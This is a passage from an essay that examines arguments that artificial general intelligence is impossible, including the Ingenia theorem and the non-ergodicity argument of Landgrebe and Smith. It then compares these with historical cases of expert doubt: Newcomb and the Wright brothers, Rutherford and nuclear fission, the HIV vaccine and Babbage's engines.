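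A defender of the theorem could answer that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases, because people with pen and paper can follow any procedure, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the working on paper, since each step is simple. If the examples leave out both the working and the key, no method will learn to predict the results, but a human onlooker couldn't predict them either, so this failure doesn't show a lack of general intelligence.

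According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij stated the theorem more narrowly in a talk, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification matters because additional assumptions are what make learning possible. But *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) restates the result without the qualification. It claims that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and does not address Guerzhoy's objection.

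Every practical learning method favours some rules over others, a tendency known as its inductive bias, and no method can learn without one. The networks that learned to classify ImageNet favour rules that treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, which suits photographs. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, includes the "no free lunch" result that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. After a long run of ones, half of all possible rules continue with a one and half with a zero, so predicting another one is right no more often, on average, than predicting a zero. The result applies to humans as much as to machines, and both succeed in practice because the world is much more regular than a rule chosen at random from all possible rules.

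Guerzhoy allows that nobody may ever discover a bias that suits general intelligence. This is the difficulty objection again, with the right bias as the missing idea. It may be true, but the Ingenia theorem is not evidence for it, because the theorem concerns methods that must work on every distribution, and engineers only need a method that works on the distribution we actually face.

Even a corrected proof would apply only to imitating humans. In AI-by-Learning, a program gets credit only for doing what a human might do, so the proof would not show that it is hard to train a program on a score that can exceed human level, such as games won.

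### Complex systems and a losing gamble

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because human intelligence comes from a kind of system that nobody can model adequately. Computers run algorithms, they argue, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Faster computers would not help, in their view, because the obstacle is the lack of an adequate model rather than the number of steps a computation takes. They set out the argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defend it in a recent essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

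They call such systems complex in a technical sense. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that depend on context. The system exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium, and evolves, so that even the variables needed to describe it may change. A person living among other people is complex in this sense. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex, since a few equations describe its motion.

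The mathematical core of the argument is the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. In a bottle of water at rest, any one molecule will in the long run spend as much time in each part of the bottle as any other, so a record of one molecule's wanderings gives the same picture as a snapshot of all of them. For a quantity X that varies over time, the condition is

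lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X],

where the left side is the average over time in a single history and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic for X if the two sides differ or the average over time never settles down.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. Someone who starts with $100 and plays two rounds will end up with $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. A typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.95 per round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible histories is about $13,150,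 while the median player has 52 cents and only about one player in seven is ahead. A few enormous fortunes account for the high average, and almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly everything.

### From the gamble to impossibility

A model's average error on its training examples is a good guide to its later performance if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so later cases will always come from a different distribution, and a low training error doesn't guarantee good performance on them. They conclude that there will be no AGI, because nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces and therefore nobody can build an adequate model of it from data.

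The gamble is a counterexample to part of this inference, because it is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example is simple and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. In that case, irregularity rather than non-ergodicity would make a system impossible to model, and they need a separate argument that organisms are too irregular for any model to capture.

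A model can also remain useful when the distribution changes. Suppose a program is trained on two rounds of play, in which fortunes range from $36 to $225. If it has learned how the coin changes a player's wealth, it will also be right about someone with 52 cents, but it would be wrong if the casino changed the factors that multiply players' wealth. Whether learning carries over to new conditions depends on what has changed and what the program learned, and we can't determine either from a general theorem about guarantees.

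The lack of a guarantee does not prove that a machine would fail, and people have no guarantee either. Doctors who trained in the 1990s treated patients with Covid in 2020. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They also describe themselves as strict materialists, so they believe that a physical system does this. If a brain can cope with a future unlike its past, that difference alone does not prevent a machine from doing the same.

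Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests that are continually renewed, because machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, that reason is already false, since almost any long paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and machines can cope with those. The prediction is reasonable and worth testing if it is about new kinds of problem, but they cannot use a forecast as a premise in a proof. They are more careful about existing tests, which they criticise at length while accepting that a flawed test does not show that the ability is missing.

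### Two appeals to theory

Some critics answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem of 1989. According to the theorem, a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can, given enough units, approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, then some network can approximate it just as closely.

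Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and does not guarantee that training on limited data will find it. They also point out that the theorem covers only a bounded range of inputs, so a network can match a sine curve almost perfectly between 0 and 10 and be badly wrong at 11. Their other objection, that people do not embody a fixed function, is weaker. Someone who answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday may still be following one rule that takes both the question and her memories as inputs.

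The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a claim about physics which implies that a computer could in theory simulate a brain. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules. In 1985 David Deutsch extended the idea to physical objects. He proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain, though it may have to be a quantum computer.

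Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, they say the principle is a conjecture that physics supports only in artificial or highly idealised settings. Second, the simulation would require the right equations and the exact starting state of some 10^26 particles and of the brain's surroundings, which nobody could obtain. Third, even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain, and would not predict how an open environment will develop.

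It is fair to call the principle a conjecture. The point about particles shows that copying a particular brain atom by atom is hopeless, but an engineer who wants a working mind doesn't need to copy an existing one, just as parents produce new brains without measuring any particles. The last answer works against Landgrebe and Smith, because any person has only one history. A faithful simulation of a mathematician would prove theorems even if it couldn't forecast the weather, the stock market, or what the original mathematician would do next. AGI requires a machine that can act as competently as humans do in a world they cannot predict.

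### Whether a machine must model the whole human

Landgrebe and Smith argue that partial models will never be enough because intelligent behaviour needs the whole human system in working order. They point out that even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs it. This is evidence about how humans work. A torn tendon stops a horse from galloping, but that doesn't show that a car needs tendons. AGI is defined by performance, and a machine could meet that standard by means quite unlike ours.

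The good regulator theorem, a result from control theory, gives these attempted proofs little support. It states that the simplest of the best possible controllers for a system must behave like a model of that system. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this holds only for optimal control and that a controller can be good enough without being optimal. The theorem also concerns only a model of the system being controlled. A machine that ran a power station perfectly might need a model of the power station, but not of the engineer it replaced.

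*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the simpler objection that people built the internet and the global economy without being able to model either accurately. A commenter replied that this misses the point, because Landgrebe and Smith's complaint is that no set of examples could represent human intelligence, so training could not produce it even by accident, rather than that engineers fail to understand what they build. This is a better reading of the argument, but the commenter also doubted that an accurate model of human intelligence is necessary, since a rough one might be enough to help create something more intelligent.

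Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to practical intelligence, the skill that unconsciously guides most human action. They say that training data for it could never be available. Written text captures little of it, but a child learns to catch a ball by trying and missing, and a robot that can throw and catch can collect the same kind of experience. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine can't learn from such experience.

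Their conclusion is also less definite than it first appears. They describe it as the claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, which would apply to any builder. But at the end of the essay, they write that they "do not think that the human mind is capable of creating mathematics" that captures complex systems as wholes, even with the help of optimisation programs. This is the strong version of the difficulty objection, stated as a belief about human ability. It would not rule out AGI created by a builder with better mathematics than ours, or by a process like natural selection, which produced human brains without mathematics.

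## Hard goals reached soon after experts doubted them

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), argued that nobody could build a machine to carry even one man through the air without first discovering "some new metal or some new force". The Wright brothers flew 27 months later with neither. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. People who reject the difficulty objection often cite these two cases. How strongly the cases support their view depends on what Newcomb and Rutherford claimed, and on why people still tell these stories.

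### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Newcomb's main argument was that flight gets harder as machines get larger. If one flying machine has the same shape as another but is twice as long, wide and high, it has 2³ = 8 times the weight but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square metre of its wings has to carry twice as much. Newcomb inferred that the smallest possible machine would be the first to fly, and that it would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect. He saw the same rule in animals, where the largest flier is the condor, which weighs much less than a man. He thought a machine that could carry a man would require a metal so light and stiff that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as rigid as a board and weigh no more than a ton.

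His arithmetic is right, and the Wrights had run into the problem as boys, when they built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. But lift also grows with the square of speed. A machine that carries twice the load on each square metre can stay up by flying √2 times as fast, which takes about 41 per cent more power for each pound of weight. Whether it could fly therefore depended on how much power an engine could produce for its weight, and engines were improving quickly. In the same month as Newcomb's article, the engineer Octave Chanute introduced a lecture by Wilbur Wright in Chicago. He said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that this had changed greatly since (Wright 1901, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*). The Wrights' petrol engine of 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.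 They didn't need a new metal either, because they stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced one wing above another with struts and wire.

Newcomb also objected that a ship with a broken engine floats, while a flying machine would fall "like a wounded bird". In The Independent in October 1903, he asked how a pilot could ever stop without falling, since only speed keeps an aeroplane up (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). The Wrights had already shown how in the autumn of 1902, when they made nearly a thousand glides without an engine. A glider keeps its speed until it is just above the ground, then slides to a halt.

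Newcomb may never have said the line most often quoted against him, that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* dates it to 1902 but notes that everyone who repeats it omits a source. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes a more careful statement from him, that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could produce a practicable machine for flying long distances. That was still wrong, but it covered only the technology of the day and left room for new discoveries.

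### Langley in the river

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was as eminent as Newcomb and disagreed with him. In 1896 Langley flew an unpiloted steam-driven model for a minute and a half. In an essay reprinted by Library of America (2013), he declared that he had finished the part of the work that seemed to be his, "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight". He then built a full-sized version for the US government. On 7 October 1903 his crew launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac with his assistant Charles Manly aboard, and it went straight into the river. A second launch on 8 December also failed.

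Two days after the first launch, the New York Times printed an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which the forum user AernaLingus has transcribed. Its writer granted that Langley's mathematics was probably sound and blamed the failure on the gap between calculations and what workmen can make out of wood and canvas. The writer then argued from evolution that if a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in one to ten million years. The writer multiplied by a thousand because a bird keeps trying to fly, while a machine is passive matter that does nothing to improve itself.

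Moravec and Chalmers expect engineers to be faster than evolution, and the Wrights were. The brothers began work in 1899 and flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. But the editorial writer had no evidence for the factor of a thousand, so the prediction's failure is weak evidence about better-founded estimates.

### What the Wrights solved

Wilbur Wright told a Chicago audience in 1901 that builders already knew how to make good enough wings and light enough engines. *The Wright Brothers* quotes him as saying that the remaining problem was the inability to balance and steer, and that everything else was minor by comparison. He was too optimistic about the wings, but he had identified the problem that had defeated most of his predecessors.

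The Wright brothers described how they solved the problem of balance in The Century in 1908. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, who died after a crash in 1896, had balanced by shifting his body. That works for a small glider, but gusts push harder on larger wings while the pilot's weight stays the same. Other designers set the wings in a shallow V so that the machine would right itself, but it rocked from side to side in a wind. The Wrights gave up on automatic balance and had the pilot do the balancing. To control roll, he twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and gained lift. He raised or lowered the nose with a horizontal rudder in front.

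The third axis, yaw, is the swing of the nose to left or right, and it surprised the Wright brothers. In 1901 they found that the wing with the steeper angle also met more resistance and fell back, which turned the glider the wrong way. A fixed rear fin made this dangerously worse. They fixed the problem with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the twisting wings.

Their second problem was that the gliders produced far too little lift. Designers at the time calculated lift with the formula

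L = s × V² × A × c,

where L is the lift in pounds, V the speed of the air in miles per hour, A the wing area in square feet, and c a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Smeaton coefficient, s, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air squarely at one mile per hour. The usual value was 0.005. It came from John Smeaton, an English engineer who had worked on windmills, and according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission people had accepted it for almost 150 years.

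NASA gives the design figures for the 1901 glider, which weighed 100 pounds and was supposed to lift itself and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. Its wings had an area of 308 square feet. With the old coefficient, the formula yields the required 250 pounds if c is about 0.72:

0.005 × 15² × 308 × 0.72 ≈ 250.

From their own flights, the Wrights worked out that s was closer to 0.0033. With that value the same wings lift much less:

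0.0033 × 15² × 308 × 0.72 ≈ 165.

The old coefficient therefore overstated lift by a factor of 0.005/0.0033, or about 1.52. The modern value is 0.00326, so the Wrights' correction was nearly exact. The right number was already in print, along with several wrong ones. NASA puts the range of published values at 0.0027 to 0.005, and Wilbur noticed that Langley and the US Weather Bureau had both obtained results about two-thirds as large as Smeaton's.

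The glider developed about 83 pounds of lift, roughly a third of what was predicted, and the error in Smeaton's coefficient was too small to explain the whole shortfall. Much of the rest came from the lift coefficient, c. Lilienthal's published values were correct for his own short, rounded wings, but the Wrights had applied them to long rectangular ones. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel with a balance that compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate, so the result didn't depend on Smeaton's coefficient. They measured nearly fifty shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5.

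The Wright brothers measured more wind pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted all their predecessors. To check the result, they fixed two plates to a weather vane at 80 degrees to each other. If the measurement was right, the vane would swing away from the wind instead of pointing into it, and it did.

A propeller is a wing that travels in a spiral, so the new tables also helped the brothers design propellers. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but after a century of ships' propellers the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers developed their own theory over months of argument. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had achieved.

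On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, the Wright brothers made four flights in front of five witnesses. The first lasted 12 seconds. The last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour. They had still not fully solved the problem of balance. Their next machines sometimes rolled over while turning, and they did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905.

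### Money and followers

Langley had $50,000 from the government and $20,000 from a Smithsonian fund, according to Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, and Maxim spent $100,000 before he gave up. The Wrights paid for everything themselves and described the cost as no more than they could afford for recreation. A common estimate of their spending up to the first powered flight is about $1,000, one-seventieth of Langley's budget. The engine Manly built for Langley gave 52 horsepower, more than four times the power of the Wrights' engine. The Wrights thought it wasteful to put expensive machinery on "wings which no one knew how to manage".

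This fits McCarthy's advice to get the Einsteins before the Manhattan Project. But the Wrights' ideas, unlike Einstein's, were about method. The brothers measured carefully, distrusted their reference books and picked the right problem to work on. In 1973 McCarthy similarly blamed the slow progress of AI on wrong ideas about method. Somebody else might soon have done what the Wrights did. The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in France in 1906, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909.

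Newcomb was not persuaded. Hansen, Taylor and colleagues (2003) include his 1908 article "Aviation Declared a Failure" in *The Wind and Beyond*, a documentary history of aerodynamics. *They Wouldn't Believe* attributes the disbelief that met the first reports of the Wrights' flights partly to the explanations that he and other scientists had published. If a famous sceptic can keep people from noticing a success, he can probably also discourage some of them from attempting one.

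### What Rutherford said

In a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford doubted that splitting atoms could be a source of energy, but reports differ on how he qualified this. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked under him at Cambridge, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and a newspaper had celebrated them on its front page, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. In The Times's version, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, Rutherford said that a single collision might release much more energy than the proton had brought, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Today in Science History gives a different wording of the same report. Another version limits the claim to the means and knowledge then available, and the Calgary Daily Herald's, in the quotation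 collection *Ernest Rutherford*, adds that the knowledge might be of practical value "some day". A news-agency summary in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) left out all the qualifications, and the remark became famous in roughly that form.

Rutherford was right about proton beams. Protons and lithium nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons miss or slow down before they can hit a nucleus. If each proton takes half a million electronvolts (a unit of energy) to accelerate and one in a hundred million hits, which is about the right order of magnitude for Cockcroft and Walton's machine, each hit requires 50 trillion electronvolts. It releases 17 million, so the operator uses about three million times as much energy as she gets back.

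The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford was trying to make a forecast. Jenkin, quoted in Backreaction, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a better way into the nucleus, and that he played down atomic energy in public as a "deliberate policy" to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace. That fear gives him a motive but does not prove he misled the public, and in 1933 he had no workable method to conceal. Still, if Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous wrong prediction is not evidence of how well experts can predict.

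### Why fission was the missing fact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read about the speech in The Times and was irritated. He later said that he saw a way round the problem while waiting at a traffic light in Southampton Row. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. Most accounts say Szilard had the idea within days of the speech, but they vary on the date, and the earliest firm evidence is the patent applications he filed in 1934.

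The crucial quantity is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons from one reaction that go on to cause another. Starting from N₀ neutrons, the number after n generations is

N = N₀ × kⁿ.

After fifty generations, a thousand neutrons become about five if k is 0.9 and about 117,000 if k is 1.1. Splitting lithium with a proton releases no new protons, so k was zero for Cockcroft and Walton's reaction, and no improvement to their machine could have changed that.

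Szilard had the principle but didn't know of an element that would work. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. In Rome, Enrico Fermi had been bombarding uranium with neutrons since 1934. He had almost certainly split it, but he thought the products were new elements heavier than uranium, which the Royal Society describes as the accepted interpretation in 1937. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the products as barium, which has a little over half the mass of uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts. That same month Szilard, who had lost hope in indium, told the British Admiralty that it need not keep his patent.

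Fermi was still doubtful. Szilard recalled that Fermi first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, put the chance at perhaps ten per cent. By the spring of 1939, teams in New York and Paris had found that fission releases extra neutrons. Uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, releases an average of about 2.5 neutrons per fission, so a chain reaction grows if more than 40 per cent of those neutrons split another nucleus.

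From then on, the physicists knew what value of k they had to reach. Neutrons escape through the surface of a pile of uranium, but surface grows with the square of the pile's size and volume with the cube, so a larger pile loses a smaller share. Newcomb used the same rule to argue against the aeroplane, but it helps the builder of a reactor. Impurities absorb other neutrons. In 1941 Fermi's measurements on a test pile gave a k of about 0.87, however large the pile. With purer graphite and uranium, his team got k to about 1.0006 in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first reactor ran at half a watt.

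The Manhattan Project had begun that year and eventually spent $2 billion. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina point out that very little of the money went on new nuclear physics, because physicists had already done that work. The hard problems were in engineering, such as separating uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. They argue that AI is different because nobody understands the principles of intelligence or agrees on how to recognise general intelligence in a machine.

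The bomb is a poor precedent for spending heavily before the principles are known, but the aeroplane shows that builders can sometimes proceed with less theory than the bomb's builders had. The Wrights could not have explained why a curved wing produces the lift it does, but their tables of measurements were enough to design from. Gradient descent relies even less on understanding.

### Nerve and imagination

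In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways experts go wrong about the future. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

Clarke used Newcomb to illustrate the failure of nerve, which seems mostly fair. Newcomb could have worked out that speed makes up for small wings, and he could have asked Chanute about engines. He did allow for undiscovered facts. He even wondered whether a being who understood molecules could explain them to us any better than we could explain a ship's engines to a fish, which anticipates McGinn's idea of cognitive closure. But he was wrong to think that flight required a new discovery.

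Clarke uses Rutherford as his example of a failure of imagination. This fits only if Rutherford meant that nobody would ever get power from atoms, and in most versions of the speech his claim is narrower. Fermi's ten per cent estimate is hard to count as either of Clarke's kinds of failure, since events with a one-in-ten chance do happen one time in ten.

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He had just spent a discouraging summer with a glider that produced only a third of the lift it should have, and he had not yet discovered why. His forecast was worse than Fermi's, even though he had better information than Newcomb. His mistake is more useful than Newcomb's to critics of the difficulty objection, because nobody could dismiss him as an outsider or accuse him of lacking nerve.

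Clarke's categories are much easier to apply in hindsight. The Wrights recalled that by 1900 the public classed people who worked on flight with the inventors of perpetual motion. Someone who rejected both would have shown good sense about perpetual motion but a failure of nerve about flight.

### How far the inference goes

Newcomb anticipated the argument from past breakthroughs, writing that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference about a wonder that people had long sought and never found. His logic was right, though he was wrong about flight. Other sceptical judgements in the same article hold up well. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and Newcomb agreed with the scientists who called this absurd. The usual lists of expert predictions leave out cases like rainmaking and perpetual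 motion, where the sceptics were right.

How much weight an expert's doubt deserves depends on how often experts dismiss goals that people never reach and how often they dismiss goals that people do reach. Suppose experts dismiss 90 per cent of the goals that are never reached and 30 per cent of those that are. Someone who gave a goal a 50 per cent chance of success should then lower her estimate to 25 per cent when she hears that experts have dismissed it. If experts dismissed 90 per cent of both kinds, their dismissal should not change her estimate at all. The stories of Newcomb and Rutherford show only that experts sometimes dismiss goals that people later reach. This means expert doubt does not prove that a goal will fail, but showing that it is weak evidence would require a sample of goals selected without regard to whether they were reached.

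The choice of experts also matters. Newcomb was an astronomer, but Langley, Chanute and Lilienthal had worked on flight for years, and they thought it could be done. Their optimism is not independent evidence, though, because people who think a goal is hopeless seldom spend years on it.

The two cases also differ in how much evidence people had beforehand that the goal was possible. Birds showed that flight was possible, although no bird was heavy enough to settle whether a machine could carry a man. By 1901 there was better evidence, because Lilienthal had flown in gliders and Langley's powered model had flown without a pilot. Tom Crouch, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the model and Langley's belief in flight, given his reputation, convinced the Wrights that it could be done.

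Radioactivity was only partial proof that nuclear power was possible. It showed that nuclei contain vast amounts of energy and release some of it, but at a rate that nobody could alter. In 1933 no physicist knew of a nuclear chain reaction anywhere. One had occurred naturally in a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, about two billion years earlier, but French scientists discovered this only in 1972. People can therefore reach a goal quickly without complete proof that it is possible. Nor does such proof guarantee quick success, since fusion powers the sun but still does not power a commercial plant.

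The human brain is stronger evidence that AGI is possible than birds were for passenger flight, because the brain already has general intelligence, while no bird, not even the condor, could carry a passenger. But the brain falls short of superhuman intelligence, just as the condor fell short of passenger flight. Aeroplanes surpassed every bird in speed and load, so engineers can exceed what nature has produced, but this one case doesn't show that intelligence can be raised as far above its natural level.

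Once the Wrights and Fermi had identified the right problem, they could measure how far they were from solving it. The Wrights' 1901 glider had a third of the lift it needed, and Fermi's 1941 pile had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.87 and needed 1. McCarthy had no comparable figure for AI in 1972.

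## Hard goals that came late or never

Knowing how far away a goal is doesn't guarantee reaching it quickly. Fusion researchers have known since 1955 roughly how hot, dense and well insulated their fuel has to be, but nobody has yet sold electricity from a fusion reactor. Critics who cite fusion as evidence for the difficulty objection still have to explain why it is late, because people can also miss a goal because physics forbids it, or reach it and find that it isn't worth the price. Neither outcome is much evidence about the limits of human ingenuity.

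### Forbidden, too expensive or abandoned

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines. Physicists established the conservation of energy, which explains why these machines fail, only in the 1840s. Suppose an inventor connects a motor to a generator and runs the motor on the generator's current. If a tenth of the energy escapes as heat on each trip round, only 35 per cent remains after ten trips, and the machine soon stops. A machine without friction could keep turning, but it would have no energy to spare for useful work, and a cleverer inventor could not change that. The Academy was right about seventy years before anyone could fully explain why, so doubt is sometimes sound even without a theory behind it.

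Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold with furnaces and acids, which rearrange atoms but cannot change their nuclei, and so cannot turn one element into another. Physicists at Harvard managed it in 1941, when they made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury with neutrons. In 1980 Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley made a few thousand atoms of gold from bismuth, and he put the cost at more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other sometimes lose three protons and become gold, but four years of collider runs produced only 29 trillionths of a gram. Physicists have therefore done what the alchemists attempted, but not profitably. Building a superhuman machine would be a similar success if it cost far more to run than the people it outperformed.

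From 1976 to 2003, Concorde made scheduled supersonic flights across the Atlantic, carrying about a hundred people at a time in three and a half hours. It burned roughly as much fuel as a jumbo jet with four times as many passengers, and few routes were left after the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Airlines flew only 14 of the aircraft. Airliners are slower now because airlines chose cheaper tickets over shorter journeys, so the drop in top speed doesn't show that engineers have become less capable since the 1970s.

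### Forty years without an HIV vaccine

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced the discovery of the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial in people began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped, but no vaccine has worked well enough to use.

Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* lists the main attempts to make an HIV vaccine. Monitors halted a trial of Merck's vaccine in 2007 because the vaccine seemed to raise the risk of infection in some men. A regimen tested in Thailand in the RV144 trial reduced infections by 31 per cent over three and a half years, but a redesigned version gave no protection in South Africa. Researchers stopped trials of two other vaccines in 2021 and 2023 because neither vaccine was working.

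The Thai result is weaker than it sounds. Half of the roughly 16,400 volunteers in the main analysis received the vaccine, and 51 of them caught HIV, compared with 74 in the placebo group. That is a reduction of 31 per cent (1 − 51/74). If the vaccine did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25. De Miguel writes in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no HIV vaccine has yet shown protective efficacy in a large trial. That statement doesn't account for the Thai figure, but it is a reasonable judgement after the failure in South Africa.

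HIV hides under a coat of sugars like those on human cells, mutates extremely fast and changes shape during infection. The immune system also tends to attack the virus's most conspicuous parts, which differ from one strain to the next. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) compares these parts to decoys. Researchers also lack the existence proof that earlier vaccine makers had. People who survived smallpox were immune afterwards, so a vaccine only had to produce a response known to occur naturally. Hardly anyone clears HIV without treatment. Some infected people eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, which work against many strains, but only after years of infection, too late to clear the virus.

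Many researchers are now trying to produce these antibodies with a series of vaccinations. The first activates rare immune cells that could develop into ones that make the antibodies, and later ones guide that development. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, this approach raised antibodies to a protective level in only one monkey with an ordinary immune system, and fewer than half of the animals responded at all. Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine prevents infection in people to be at least five years away. A licensed vaccine is therefore unlikely before the mid-2030s, half a century after Heckler's announcement.

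Drugs have met part of the need. Combinations introduced in 1996 turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one, and other drugs prevent it. In a 2024 trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received twice-yearly injections of lenacapavir caught the virus. About 1.3 million people worldwide still caught HIV that year, because many people at risk don't get such drugs.

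These successes make a vaccine harder to test. If 2 per cent of unprotected volunteers catch HIV each year, a comparison group of 5,000 will have 100 infections a year. If everyone in that group takes a drug that prevents 95 per cent of infections, it will have only five. Researchers can't ethically withhold the drug, so they need far larger trials or a different design. Gray's paper addresses this problem.

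A highly effective HIV vaccine is a much better example of a goal that has defeated human ingenuity than Concorde or perpetual motion, although nobody has shown that such a vaccine is possible. The long failure is not explained by a law of physics or by neglect. Funders spent more than $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research through most of the 2010s.

### Babbage's engines

In 1837 the English mathematician Charles Babbage described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer made of brass and steel. It was to store numbers on columns of toothed wheels and do arithmetic in a separate unit. Punched cards, an idea he took from silk looms, specified each operation and the numbers it used. Wikipedia's *Analytical engine* calls it the first design for a general-purpose computer, because it could repeat steps and choose between them according to earlier results. To find how many times 5 goes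 into 17, for example, a program could keep subtracting 5, which gives 12, 7, 2 and −3, and move to a different set of cards when the result became negative. Given enough time and storage, such a machine could carry out any computation that a modern computer can. Nobody built it, and comparable machines did not appear until the 1940s.

Babbage had already failed to finish a simpler machine, his first Difference Engine, which was meant to calculate and print mathematical tables using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have differences of 3, 5 and 7, which rise by 2 each time. A machine that holds 16, 7 and 2 can therefore find the next square with two additions, 7 + 2 = 9 and 16 + 9 = 25. The same method works for more complicated formulas if the machine holds more layers of differences.

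The British government spent about £17,500 on Babbage's engine between 1823 and 1842, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives. Joseph Clement, the engineer Babbage employed, made about half of the 25,000 parts and assembled a small section that still works. Clement stopped work in 1833 after the two men quarrelled over payment and moving the workshop. Babbage told ministers that he had since thought of a better machine, which made them less willing to pay for the old one. History Answers' *The first computer* attributes the government's withdrawal to the lack of visible progress.

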